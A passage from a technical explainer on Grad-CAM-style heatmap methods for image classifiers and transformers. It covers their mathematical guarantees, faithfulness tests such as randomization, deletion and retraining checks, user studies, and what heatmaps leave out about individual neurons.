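HiResCAM loses its guarantee when the network has several fully connected layers, as VGG-16 does, because the effect of one position can then depend on another. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(a + b − 3), where a and b are activations at two positions. If both equal 2, the output is 1. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each position a value of 2, for a total of 4. Setting either activation to zero would reduce the output to zero. Each position matters only in combination with the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the output between them.

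Draelos and Carin said that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to mark only relevant places in these networks. They knew of no gradient method that offered a class-specific guarantee for every architecture and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommended CAM on a network with average pooling, or HiResCAM on one with a single fully connected layer.

Even where the proof holds, it applies to positions in the last layer's feature maps, not to pixels. In VGG-16, each position appears in the overlay as a square about 16 pixels wide, but its activation depends on a much larger patch of the photograph, called its receptive field. One 3 × 3 filter covers a patch 3 pixels wide, and a second one applied to its output covers 5. After a pooling step halves the map's width and height, each further 3 × 3 filter widens the patch by 4 pixels instead of 2.

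*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives a general formula for how receptive fields grow through a network's layers. For VGG-16, the formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide at the last convolutional layer and 212 after the final pooling step, in photographs 224 pixels wide. For ResNet-50 it gives 483 pixels, so every activation in the last layer can depend on the entire photograph.

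The pixels in a receptive field don't all have the same influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, and that the effective area is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Placing an activation at the centre of its receptive field is therefore reasonable, but only as an approximation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from the last layer's grid to the original pixels a "huge leap of trust".

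HiResCAM's heatmaps for the restricted VGG network are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% has no influence on the output. The network uses the pixels in between through activations centred higher up. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes spreading each grid value over the surrounding pixels in a bell shape, instead of blending only adjacent values. This represents the receptive field better on average, but it can't identify which pixels inside the field mattered for a particular photograph.

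### Other ways to weight the feature maps

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on methods in this family. Many of the methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but calculate the neuron weights differently.

Grad-CAM++ averages only the positive gradients and uses second and third derivatives to weight some positions more heavily, so that the heatmap can cover several objects of the same class. XGrad-CAM weights each gradient by the neuron's activation at that position, so positions where the neuron is inactive no longer affect the neuron's weight.

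Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM avoid gradients. Ablation-CAM sets a neuron's feature map to zero and weights the neuron by the fraction of the class score that is lost. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, masks the photograph with it, and bases the neuron's weight on the resulting class score. Both methods normally run at least part of the network again for each neuron, which means 512 times for VGG-16.

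LayerCAM weights each position by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero. Researchers also use it at earlier layers and combine the heatmaps to get finer detail.

The table shows the methods' results for the two-neuron example, where the true contributions are 0, 4 / −2, 0. The last column gives the ratios that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured for the unused strip in their composite images.

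| Method | Neuron weights | Sum before the ReLU | Unused strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 and −1 | 4, 2 / −1, 0 | 22.7% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.67 and −2 | 2.67, 1.33 / −2, 0 | 23.8% |
| Ablation-CAM | 2 and −1 | 8, 4 / −1, 0 | 21.0% |
| LayerCAM | one per position | 0, 4 / 0, 0 | not tested |
| HiResCAM | one per position | 0, 4 / −2, 0 | 0% |

XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM still put the brightest point in the top left corner because they apply one weight to a whole feature map. This happens even though XGrad-CAM's values add up to the correct score of 2 and Ablation-CAM measures exactly what each neuron adds to the score. Changing how the weight is calculated also did little to solve the problem in the strip test, where Score-CAM had a ratio of 19.9% and Grad-CAM++ had 28.8%. LayerCAM highlights the correct corner in this example, but it drops negative gradients, so one neuron's evidence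 against the class can't cancel another's evidence for it at the same position.

Finer-CAM, another method in the review, changes the target instead of the weights. It explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes, such as two species of bird, so features that support both equally drop out of the heatmap. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that no weighting rule yet guarantees faithful, finely detailed heatmaps for any model with little computation.

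### DD-CAM: a minimal set of neurons

The methods described so far combine all the neurons in a layer. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a small set of neurons that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. The search comes from delta debugging, which programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to a small part that still crashes it.

DD-CAM splits the neurons of the last convolutional layer into two groups, sets the feature maps of one group to zero and runs the remaining layers. If the top-ranked class stays the same, it discards that group and starts again with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it tries smaller ones, down to single neurons. The search ends when removing any one of the remaining neurons would change the top-ranked class. Khadka and colleagues call such a set 1-minimal. In their example, a layer has eight neurons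 and the prediction requires only neurons 2 and 4. The search discards neurons 5 to 8 together, then neuron 1 and finally neuron 3.

There may be several 1-minimal sets, and DD-CAM returns only one, which isn't necessarily the smallest possible. A neuron missing from that set may still have been important. The criterion also requires only that the top-ranked class stay the same, so the selected neurons might preserve the label "dog" while the network's confidence in it falls considerably.

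For networks with average pooling, Khadka and colleagues use a faster search that tests each neuron once, in order. They claim the same 1-minimality guarantee for it, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose neurons A, B and C add 1, 1 and −1.5 to the top class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 0.5. Removing A or B would reverse the ranking, so the search keeps both. It then removes C, which raises the lead to 2. Either A or B could now be removed without changing the prediction, but the search doesn't test them again.

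After the search, DD-CAM gives each selected neuron a weight based on how far the class score falls when that neuron alone is set to zero. It then adds up the weighted feature maps as usual. Draelos and Carin's objection still applies in VGG networks, because each selected neuron has one weight for its whole map.

Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. When they averaged the results within three groups of networks, DD-CAM did best in 15 of 18 comparisons. The table shows the running time and one of the measures, the average drop in the network's confidence when it receives only the highlighted content.

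| Networks | Grad-CAM drop | DD-CAM drop | DD-CAM's running time relative to Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 | 15.3% | 13.9% | 64 times |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 19.1% | 16.1% | 166 times |
| Vision transformers ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 | 78.5% | 8.3% | 47 times |

On the convolutional networks, DD-CAM improves the result by only 1.4 and 3.0 points and takes much more computation. The gap is far larger on 1,000 chest X-rays. Khadka and colleagues compared the heatmaps with boxes drawn by radiologists, and intersection over union was 0.263 for DD-CAM, 0.181 for the next best method and 0.060 for Grad-CAM.

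In the X-ray result, DD-CAM's heatmaps agree better with the radiologists' boxes, but this doesn't show that DD-CAM is more faithful, because the network may have partly relied on areas outside those boxes. The network was a DenseNet-121, and in the standard version of that design, Grad-CAM's weighted sum already divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last layer.

### Heatmaps for vision transformers

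Vision transformers, which make up the last row of the table, don't have convolutional feature maps. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into 196 patches and converts each into a token, which is a list of numbers. It also has a class token, which belongs to no patch and is used at the end to compute the class scores. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from all the others.

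To use Grad-CAM on such a network, software leaves out the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, in the order of the original patches. The first number in every token forms one feature map, the second forms another, and so on. Grad-CAM's equations work on these maps without change.

The heatmap depends on where in the network the software takes the tokens. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), different points emphasise different kinds of information, and tokens that have gone through more processing may preserve location less well. Taking the tokens after the last attention step fails completely in networks that classify from the class token alone, because the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token and so their gradients are all zero.

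The procedure assumes that each token still describes its own patch. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that small filters in convolutional networks tie each activation to nearby pixels, whereas attention can connect patches at any distance. Convolutional networks can also have large receptive fields, but their design concentrates the influence near the centre of each field. Attention has no such built-in limit, so a token in the corner of the grid may mostly contain information about an object in the middle of the photograph, and the heatmap would then mark the corner.

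Khadka and colleagues' results suggest that Grad-CAM can fail badly here, with an average drop of 78.5%, but they don't isolate the cause. Averaging the gradients can't be the whole explanation, because LayerCAM doesn't average them and had a drop of 94.7%. Score-CAM, which uses no gradients, had a drop of only 15.3%, so the token grid can still provide useful information about location. Ablation-CAM also uses no gradients, but its drop was 56.2%.

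For transformers, DD-CAM searches for a minimal set of patch tokens instead of a set of neurons. It always keeps the class token and sets other tokens to zero just before the final block of layers. This avoids applying one weight to a whole feature map, since each token has its own position. But the earlier layers have already mixed information between the tokens, so the prediction may require a token without requiring the patch of the photograph at that position.

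Some transformers average their patch tokens before a single linear layer instead of using a class token. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that CAM works on these without changing the network or training it further. The heatmap divides the class score exactly among the final tokens, but not among the original patches.

Displaying the attention weights doesn't solve the problem, because a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the class. Eshghi and colleagues describe a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that traces relevance backwards through the attention layers and the connections that bypass them. This accounts for the mixing between tokens, but it requires access to the network's internals and special rules for the components of a transformer.

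## Testing whether heatmaps reflect the model and help people judge it

In the restricted VGG network from the previous section, researchers knew in advance that the bottom of the photograph had no influence on the output. They don't have this kind of knowledge about ordinary trained networks, so most tests of heatmaps are indirect. Researchers compare heatmaps with object outlines, with the effects of covering parts of the image, and with heatmaps from networks whose weights they have scrambled. They also delete the highlighted pixels and measure how the output changes. In other studies, researchers test whether people who see heatmaps get better at judging a network.

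### Overlap with the object

The ImageNet localization test and the pointing game can't measure faithfulness, because they score a heatmap by how well it matches the object's location. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a heatmap that correctly highlights the tracks scores worse than one that wrongly covers the train and hides the problem a user would most want to find.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found the same difficulty with heatmaps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They point out that a heatmap can highlight a lesion because of the image's structure, the preprocessing or the network's design, even if the lesion didn't affect the output. Most of the class-specific methods they tested marked the lesion in malignant cases, but the scores of these methods differed greatly when the researchers deleted the highlighted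 patches.

A low overlap score is ambiguous too. It can mean that the heatmap misrepresents the network or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image.

### Agreement with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion, the covering method of Zeiler and Fergus, as their reference for faithfulness. They checked whether the patches that had a large effect on the class score when covered were also bright in the heatmap. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If a heatmap ranks four patches A, B, C, D and occlusion ranks them C, B, A, D, the rank correlation is 0.2.

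Over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. The earlier methods scored lower, with 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. The order of the scores supports this, but all of them are low. A correlation of 0.254 means that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.254 squared).

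Some of the disagreement may come from occlusion itself, and not only because the grey square adds something new to the photograph. If either wheel is enough to identify a bicycle, covering one wheel changes little, and occlusion ranks both wheels low. Grad-CAM also relies on gradients, which describe tiny changes, whereas covering a patch is a large change. CAM's result is a further reason for caution. CAM divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last layer, yet it agreed with occlusion less than Grad-CAM did. (CAM requires a network with average pooling, so the two figures probably come from different networks.)

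A heatmap can also correlate positively with occlusion results without reflecting anything the network has learned. Objects usually have more edges than sky or lawn, and covering an object usually lowers its class score. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, would therefore probably agree somewhat with occlusion.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some explanation methods produce images that look much like the output of an edge detector. They proposed two checks based on the idea that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is gone.

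In the weight check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input until the whole network was random. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a variant that shuffles a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones.

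When the network's weights were randomized, Grad-CAM's heatmaps and plain pixel gradients changed, but the pictures from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM had agreed with occlusion better than any other method in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, so close agreement with occlusion does not prove that a method depends on the network's training.

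For the label check, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on correct labels and another of the same design on randomly shuffled labels. The second network could only memorise its training images. It matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of them but did no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same heatmaps for both networks, it can't be explaining the relationship between images and labels. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also changed in this check, breaking into more disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation's pictures changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

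Whether some methods pass depends on how similarity is measured. With integrated gradients, a method that adds up pixel gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, but the rank correlation between the signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Grad-CAM passed except on structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. On that measure, its heatmaps for the ImageNet network Inception v3 still scored near the top, as did those of the two methods that failed. Blurred images may score highly on structural similarity even when their bright areas have moved.

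Researchers now often run the weight check before they use heatmaps. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) ran it on a plant disease classifier, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) ran it on a hand sign classifier. In both networks, Grad-CAM's heatmaps became nearly uniform once the weights in the classifier head and the final stage were random.

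Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, kept the brightest 20% of each heatmap from a deepfake detector. The check passed if the average intersection over union between heatmaps from the trained and random versions of the detector was below 0.3. This threshold is lenient, since two unrelated regions of that size would score about 0.11, and at 0.3 almost half of each heatmap's highlighted area still overlaps the other's.

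Grad-CAM could hardly have failed the weight check completely, because its formula uses the gradients from the layers being randomized. In the three-neuron "dog" network from the background section, the weights were 4, 1 and −2, and the CAM heatmap was 11 in the top left corner and 3 elsewhere. Replacing the weights with −1, 2 and 3 gives 4 in the top left and 6 elsewhere. The brightest area moves although the feature maps are the same, and the Grad-CAM heatmap changes in the same way. But depending on the weights doesn't make the heatmap correct, since the same formula highlighted the unused strip in the restricted VGG network.

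A heatmap of random dots, drawn afresh each time, would also pass the randomization test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that random noise in an explanation makes the heatmaps from before and after randomization less alike, which improves the test result while making the explanation less faithful.

The paper also argues that even a good explanation may stay similar when the upper layers are randomized, because some statistics of the network's activations barely change. For example, if the lower layers respond strongly to a bird and weakly to the sky behind it, the bird can still dominate the calculation when the upper weights are random. The checks are therefore more useful for rejecting methods that ignore the network than for ranking the methods that pass.

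### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of their heatmap brightness, brightest first, and records the probability the network gives the class after each step. If the brightest pixels mattered most, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the brightest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

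Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, and the network's confidence is 0.9 when all four are present and 0.1 when none are. A good heatmap ranks them A, B, C, D, and a poor one ranks them in reverse.

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, good heatmap | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Deletion, poor heatmap | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.688 |
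| Insertion, good heatmap | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.688 |
| Insertion, poor heatmap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.275 |

The area in the top row is the average of 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, which are the averages of each pair of neighbouring values.

Deletion and insertion results don't always agree. The plant disease and hand sign studies both ran these tests on 200 test images, removing pixels by blurring them. The table gives the range of scores for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and the score for deleting or restoring pixels in random order.

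| Test | Hand signs: heatmaps | Hand signs: random | Plant diseases: heatmaps | Plant diseases: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081–0.110 | 0.211 | 0.340–0.356 | 0.225 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.774–0.888 | 0.605 | 0.925–0.932 | 0.902 |

On hand signs, both heatmap methods clearly beat the random order, and Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on both tests. On plant diseases, removing the pixels rated most important did less damage than removing pixels at random. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread over it, so removing a compact region leaves plenty of evidence.

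That is plausible, but the random order may also be an unfair comparison. Deleting scattered pixels damages fine texture across the whole leaf, while deleting pixels in the order given by a coarse heatmap removes whole blocks and leaves the rest intact. Deleting random blocks of a similar size would be a better control.

Mandal and colleagues put more weight on insertion and on the average confidence drop, which measures how much confidence the network loses when it sees the image masked by the heatmap. Grad-CAM's drop was 41.5%, compared with 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. But a heatmap that is equally bright everywhere would leave the image unchanged and have a drop of zero. Broader heatmaps therefore tend to score better on this measure, and Grad-CAM's were broader than Grad-CAM++'s. The insertion test also showed only a small advantage over the random order. These results are fairly weak support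 for the paper's claim that the network bases its predictions on diseased tissue.

Shahid and Mehboob used a measure related to deletion on a deepfake detector with an accuracy of 97.31%. They replaced the 10% of each face image that was brightest in the heatmap with the image's average colour, then repeated this in steps of 10% up to 100%. The probability of "fake" dropped by only 0.0694, or about 7 percentage points, on average across the ten steps.

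This figure is hard to judge without the result for a random order. The average also covers all 12,037 test images, including real faces, where a good detector's probability of "fake" starts near zero and has almost no room to fall. For a version of the detector with an accuracy of 78.42%, the mean drop was −0.0104. Shahid and Mehboob call its heatmaps actively misleading. However, its drops also varied much less from image to image than the accurate detector's, so its output may have changed little whatever was masked.

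### Removing pixels and retraining

All these deletion tests give the network images unlike any in its training data. If confidence falls when half a photograph turns grey, the grey area may have covered evidence the network used, or the network may handle half-grey photographs badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these explanations with ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR greys out the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with grey areas, a loss of accuracy should come from missing information. According to Poolpol and colleagues' summary of the results, several methods performed about as well as a random ranking.

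Retraining creates a new problem, because the result describes a different network. If the original network recognises dogs by their snouts and a heatmap marks the snouts, the new network can learn to use fur instead and remain accurate. ROAR would then give a faithful heatmap a low score. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If the heatmaps for birds follow the bird's outline, the new network can learn to recognise birds by the bird-shaped grey hole.

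Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) addressed this leak with ROAD (remove and debias), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. ROAD fills each removed pixel with a slightly noisy blend of its neighbours, which makes the shape of the removed region harder to detect. It tests the original network, without retraining, on images that look more natural, although an image with a blurred patch still differs from a real photograph with one feature missing.

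### The choice of replacement in the breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted patches. Their network processes the slices of a breast MRI scan with a vision transformer, combines the results and predicts "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained it on 792 scans and tested seven heatmap methods on another 116, deleting 5% of the patches at a time.

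The experiment used four ways of deleting a patch. The first two replaced it with "black" or "white" values, which were far below or far above any in the test scans. The third used the lowest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged but blocked the patch inside the transformer's attention layers, so that it no longer took part in the computation.

The table shows the deletion areas for three of the methods and for a random order. Lower numbers are better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights from all layers with gradients for the chosen class.

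| Method | Black | Lowest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

With attention masking, Grad-CAM's heatmaps beat the random order, scoring 0.336 against 0.512, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart. With black patches, the same heatmaps score 0.347 against 0.355 and the intervals overlap, so a test that used only black patches would make them look almost worthless.

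Grad-CAM's score is nearly the same in both tests, and almost all of the change comes from the random order. Black patches seem to disrupt the network wherever they are, so even random deletion lowers the area to about a third. That is also the confidence of a network that spreads its probability evenly over three classes, so a good heatmap has almost no room to do better.

HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better than random with attention masking, though still worse than Grad-CAM. This shows that skipping the averaging of gradients is not always an improvement. It doesn't contradict the HiResCAM proof, which doesn't cover this kind of network.

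Poolpol and colleagues' results show clearly that the type of replacement determines how far a method appears to be from chance. They also say that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the type of replacement, but their evidence for this is thin for the two best methods. Although Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, they differ by at most 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlap in every column.

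Other choices in the test also affect the results. Over the first 30% of deletions, Gradient Attention Rollout (0.110) does slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.117), though these intervals overlap too. On insertion with attention masking, Grad-CAM scores highest at 0.637, compared with 0.505 for the random order.

The difference is larger when the heatmap no longer refers to one class. Some methods that display attention produce the same heatmap for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' heatmaps over all three classes to make them comparable. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512 and worse than the 0.407 for displaying the last layer's attention. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage on this network therefore seems to come from information about the class. The averaged version also used absolute gradients instead of the usual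 ReLU, which may explain part of the increase in deletion area.

The study covers one network with an accuracy of 57%. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful even to a mediocre network, but they concede that the ranking may differ on stronger ones. The ranking does differ on other transformers. Khadka and colleagues found Grad-CAM among the worst methods on ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, though they used photographs and a different measure. Attention masking, the most convincing kind of removal in the study, can't be used on convolutional networks.

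### Small changes to the image

Heatmaps can change greatly when the image barely changes. Poolpol et al. cite work by Zhang et al. and by Dombrowski et al. in which imperceptible alterations to an image changed its heatmap. Adebayo et al. mention earlier attacks by Ghorbani et al. and by Kindermans et al.

These findings are compatible with the earlier result in which Grad-CAM still located the dog and the cat after an imperceptible change made VGG-16 label the photograph "airliner". Selvaraju and colleagues designed that change to alter the class probabilities, whereas an attack on an explanation changes the image so that the heatmap moves while the prediction stays the same.

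Such changes can exist because a gradient can jump when the output barely moves. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(a − 1), where a is an activation. If a is 0.99, the output and gradient are both 0, but if a is 1.01, the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1. An attacker can search for a small change to the image that switches many of a deep network's ReLUs on or off. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the neuron weights are the same for every image, so an attack on the last-layer Grad-CAM heatmap has to change the feature maps.

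An unstable heatmap can still be faithful. In the ReLU example, the gradient did change, and a heatmap that stayed the same would not have shown that. The practical risk is that someone treats a single heatmap as a stable fact about the network when an almost identical photograph would have produced a different heatmap.

### Whether people can tell classes and networks apart

Selvaraju and colleagues made 360 explanation pictures from photographs containing two kinds of object, then asked 43 online workers to name the class each picture was meant to explain. Workers named the right class 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Adding Grad-CAM to pictures made with the Deconvolution rule raised accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37%.

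If workers could only choose between the two classes in the photograph, guessing would give 50% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation's pictures are nearly identical for both classes, so someone who names the same object both times is right once and wrong once. Grad-CAM clearly added information about the class, but workers still chose the wrong object in almost four cases out of ten. The study measured only whether people could tell which class a picture referred to, and a picture can make that obvious while misrepresenting the evidence the network used.

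In another study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with VGG-16, which is more accurate on PASCAL VOC. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers had to judge from the explanations. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16. The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

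Workers picked the better network, but most of the effect already appeared with Guided Backpropagation, whose pictures hardly change when a network's weights are random. The workers may have been responding to differences between the two designs, such as VGG-16 possibly producing sharper pictures, rather than to anything the networks had learned. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't rule this out. Both studies also used Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the weight check, instead of the plain heatmap, which passed it.

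### The doctor and nurse classifier

The best-known case of a heatmap exposing a fault is also from Selvaraju and colleagues. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The model did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced between men and women.

A network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Grad-CAM's heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the image search results used for training, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy, and its heatmaps highlighted features such as the white coat, the stethoscope and the short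 sleeves of a nurse's uniform.

The improvement confirms that the training data were a problem, but not that a heatmap was needed to find it. The researchers had already balanced the test set by gender, and comparing error rates for men and women on that set would have revealed the same pattern. A bright area over a face doesn't identify gender as the cue, since a network could use the face to detect age or a surgical mask. The heatmap showed the cue's location, and the researchers recognised gender as the likely cue from the pattern of errors and what they knew about the search results.

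### Predicting the network's behaviour and finding unknown faults

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do on new images. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested this in *It Takes Two to Tango*, with a network that answers questions about photographs. People got better at predicting its answers and mistakes after seeing about 50 examples of its behaviour. Showing them the network's confidence or maps of the image regions it used did not improve their predictions.

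Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) reached a slightly more favourable result in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their participants saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the class score back to the pixels layer by layer. The heatmaps helped participants notice some of the image features the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

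One likely reason is that heatmaps for right and wrong answers often mark the same place. Ahmed and Syfullah examined five hand signs that their network had misclassified. In all five, the heatmaps for the correct sign and for the network's answer fell on the same hand. The maps for the correct sign were tighter around the distinguishing fingers, but the most common confusion involved a detail too fine for a 14 × 14 grid to show. For five misclassified plants, Mandal and colleagues also found that both heatmaps covered the same leaf. A user can learn from these pictures that the background didn't cause the error, but not which features the network confused.

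People already had reason to suspect the bias in the doctor and nurse case. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder problem of finding a bias that the user doesn't already suspect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted misleading cues in training images so that they knew the networks relied on them, then tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested, including heatmaps, were ineffective, especially for cues without a visible location, such as a blurred background. Some heatmaps also made it look as if a network relied on a planted cue when it did not.

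## What a heatmap leaves out about the neurons behind a decision

A heatmap can pass every faithfulness test and still leave out most of what happened inside the network, because it gives only one number per position. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Grad-CAM reduces the 512 activations at each position to a single value.

### Three networks with the same heatmap

In this example, three small networks each have one or two neurons in their last layer, and each neuron has a 2 × 2 feature map. To get the class score, each network multiplies every activation by its neuron's weight and adds up the results. Because a neuron has the same weight at every position, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. The table shows how the neurons respond to one photograph.

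| Network | Neuron | Weight | Feature map | Score if the neuron is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 4, 2 / 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0, 2 / 0, 0 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 4, 2 / 3, 0 | −3 |
| 3 | B | −1 | 0, 0 / 3, 0 | 9 |

All three networks give the class a score of 6 and produce the same heatmap, with 4 in the top left corner, 2 in the top right and 0 in both bottom corners. In network 1, a single neuron is active in both top corners. In network 2, a different neuron is active in each top corner, perhaps one for snouts and one for collars. In network 3, neurons A and B are both active in the bottom left corner, where A adds 3 to the score and B subtracts 3.

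Network 3 responds to the bottom left corner, although someone who saw only the heatmap would probably conclude that the network ignored it. If a change to the photograph switched off B alone, the score would rise from 6 to 9. Draelos and Carin's guarantee still holds, because the corner's net contribution is zero. A dark area in a faithful heatmap can therefore mean that nothing there contributed to the score, or that strong positive and negative contributions cancelled out.

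This loss comes from adding up the neurons at each position, so it affects any heatmap with one number per position, including HiResCAM's. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article about interactive displays of a network's internals, also points out that a user can't tell from a saliency map which detectors at a position contributed most, because the map combines all the channels.

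For some purposes, it is useful to leave out the neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses implementation invariance, the requirement that a saliency method give identical results for two networks that behave identically. For example, replacing a neuron of weight 1 with two copies of weight 0.5 changes no output on any image, so a user who cares only about the outputs has no reason to want the explanation to change. But a method that fully meets this requirement can't reveal how the two networks differ inside.

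### Location and content

A bright area over a dog's face doesn't show whether the network responded to the fur, the shape of the head or the eyes. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a network labels "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap is brightest at the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether their colour or shape mattered. Achtibat and colleagues add that heatmaps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species, so the location alone reveals little about how the network distinguishes one bird from another.

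They then looked at the individual neurons that contributed to this prediction. One responded to red spots and another to black eyes, both at the head, while two responded to dots on the bird's torso. This dotted texture was the most relevant feature. The feature names are Achtibat and colleagues' interpretations of example images. The neuron for red spots also contributed at the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe. So two distant areas of a heatmap can reflect the same feature, and one area can reflect several.

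A heatmap shows only position and brightness, so it cannot show whether the network responded to a region's colour or its shape. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes this worse, since a single square may contain both an eye and a stripe, but even a heatmap that outlined the eye perfectly would not separate its colour from its shape. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that standard saliency maps show where a model attends but not what it perceives.

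People can misjudge which feature mattered more to a network even when the competing features are in different places, which should make them easier to separate than fur and shape. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment with networks trained on photographs that had captions printed on them. Fifty online workers saw saliency maps and judged whether the caption or the pictured object mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In one example, people thought the caption mattered more although the network relied mainly on the object.

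### Evidence against the class

Suppose neuron B in network 3 has an activation of 5 instead of 3 in the bottom left corner. The sum there is now −2, which Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets to zero, so the heatmap is still 4, 2 / 0, 0 even though the class score has fallen from 6 to 4.

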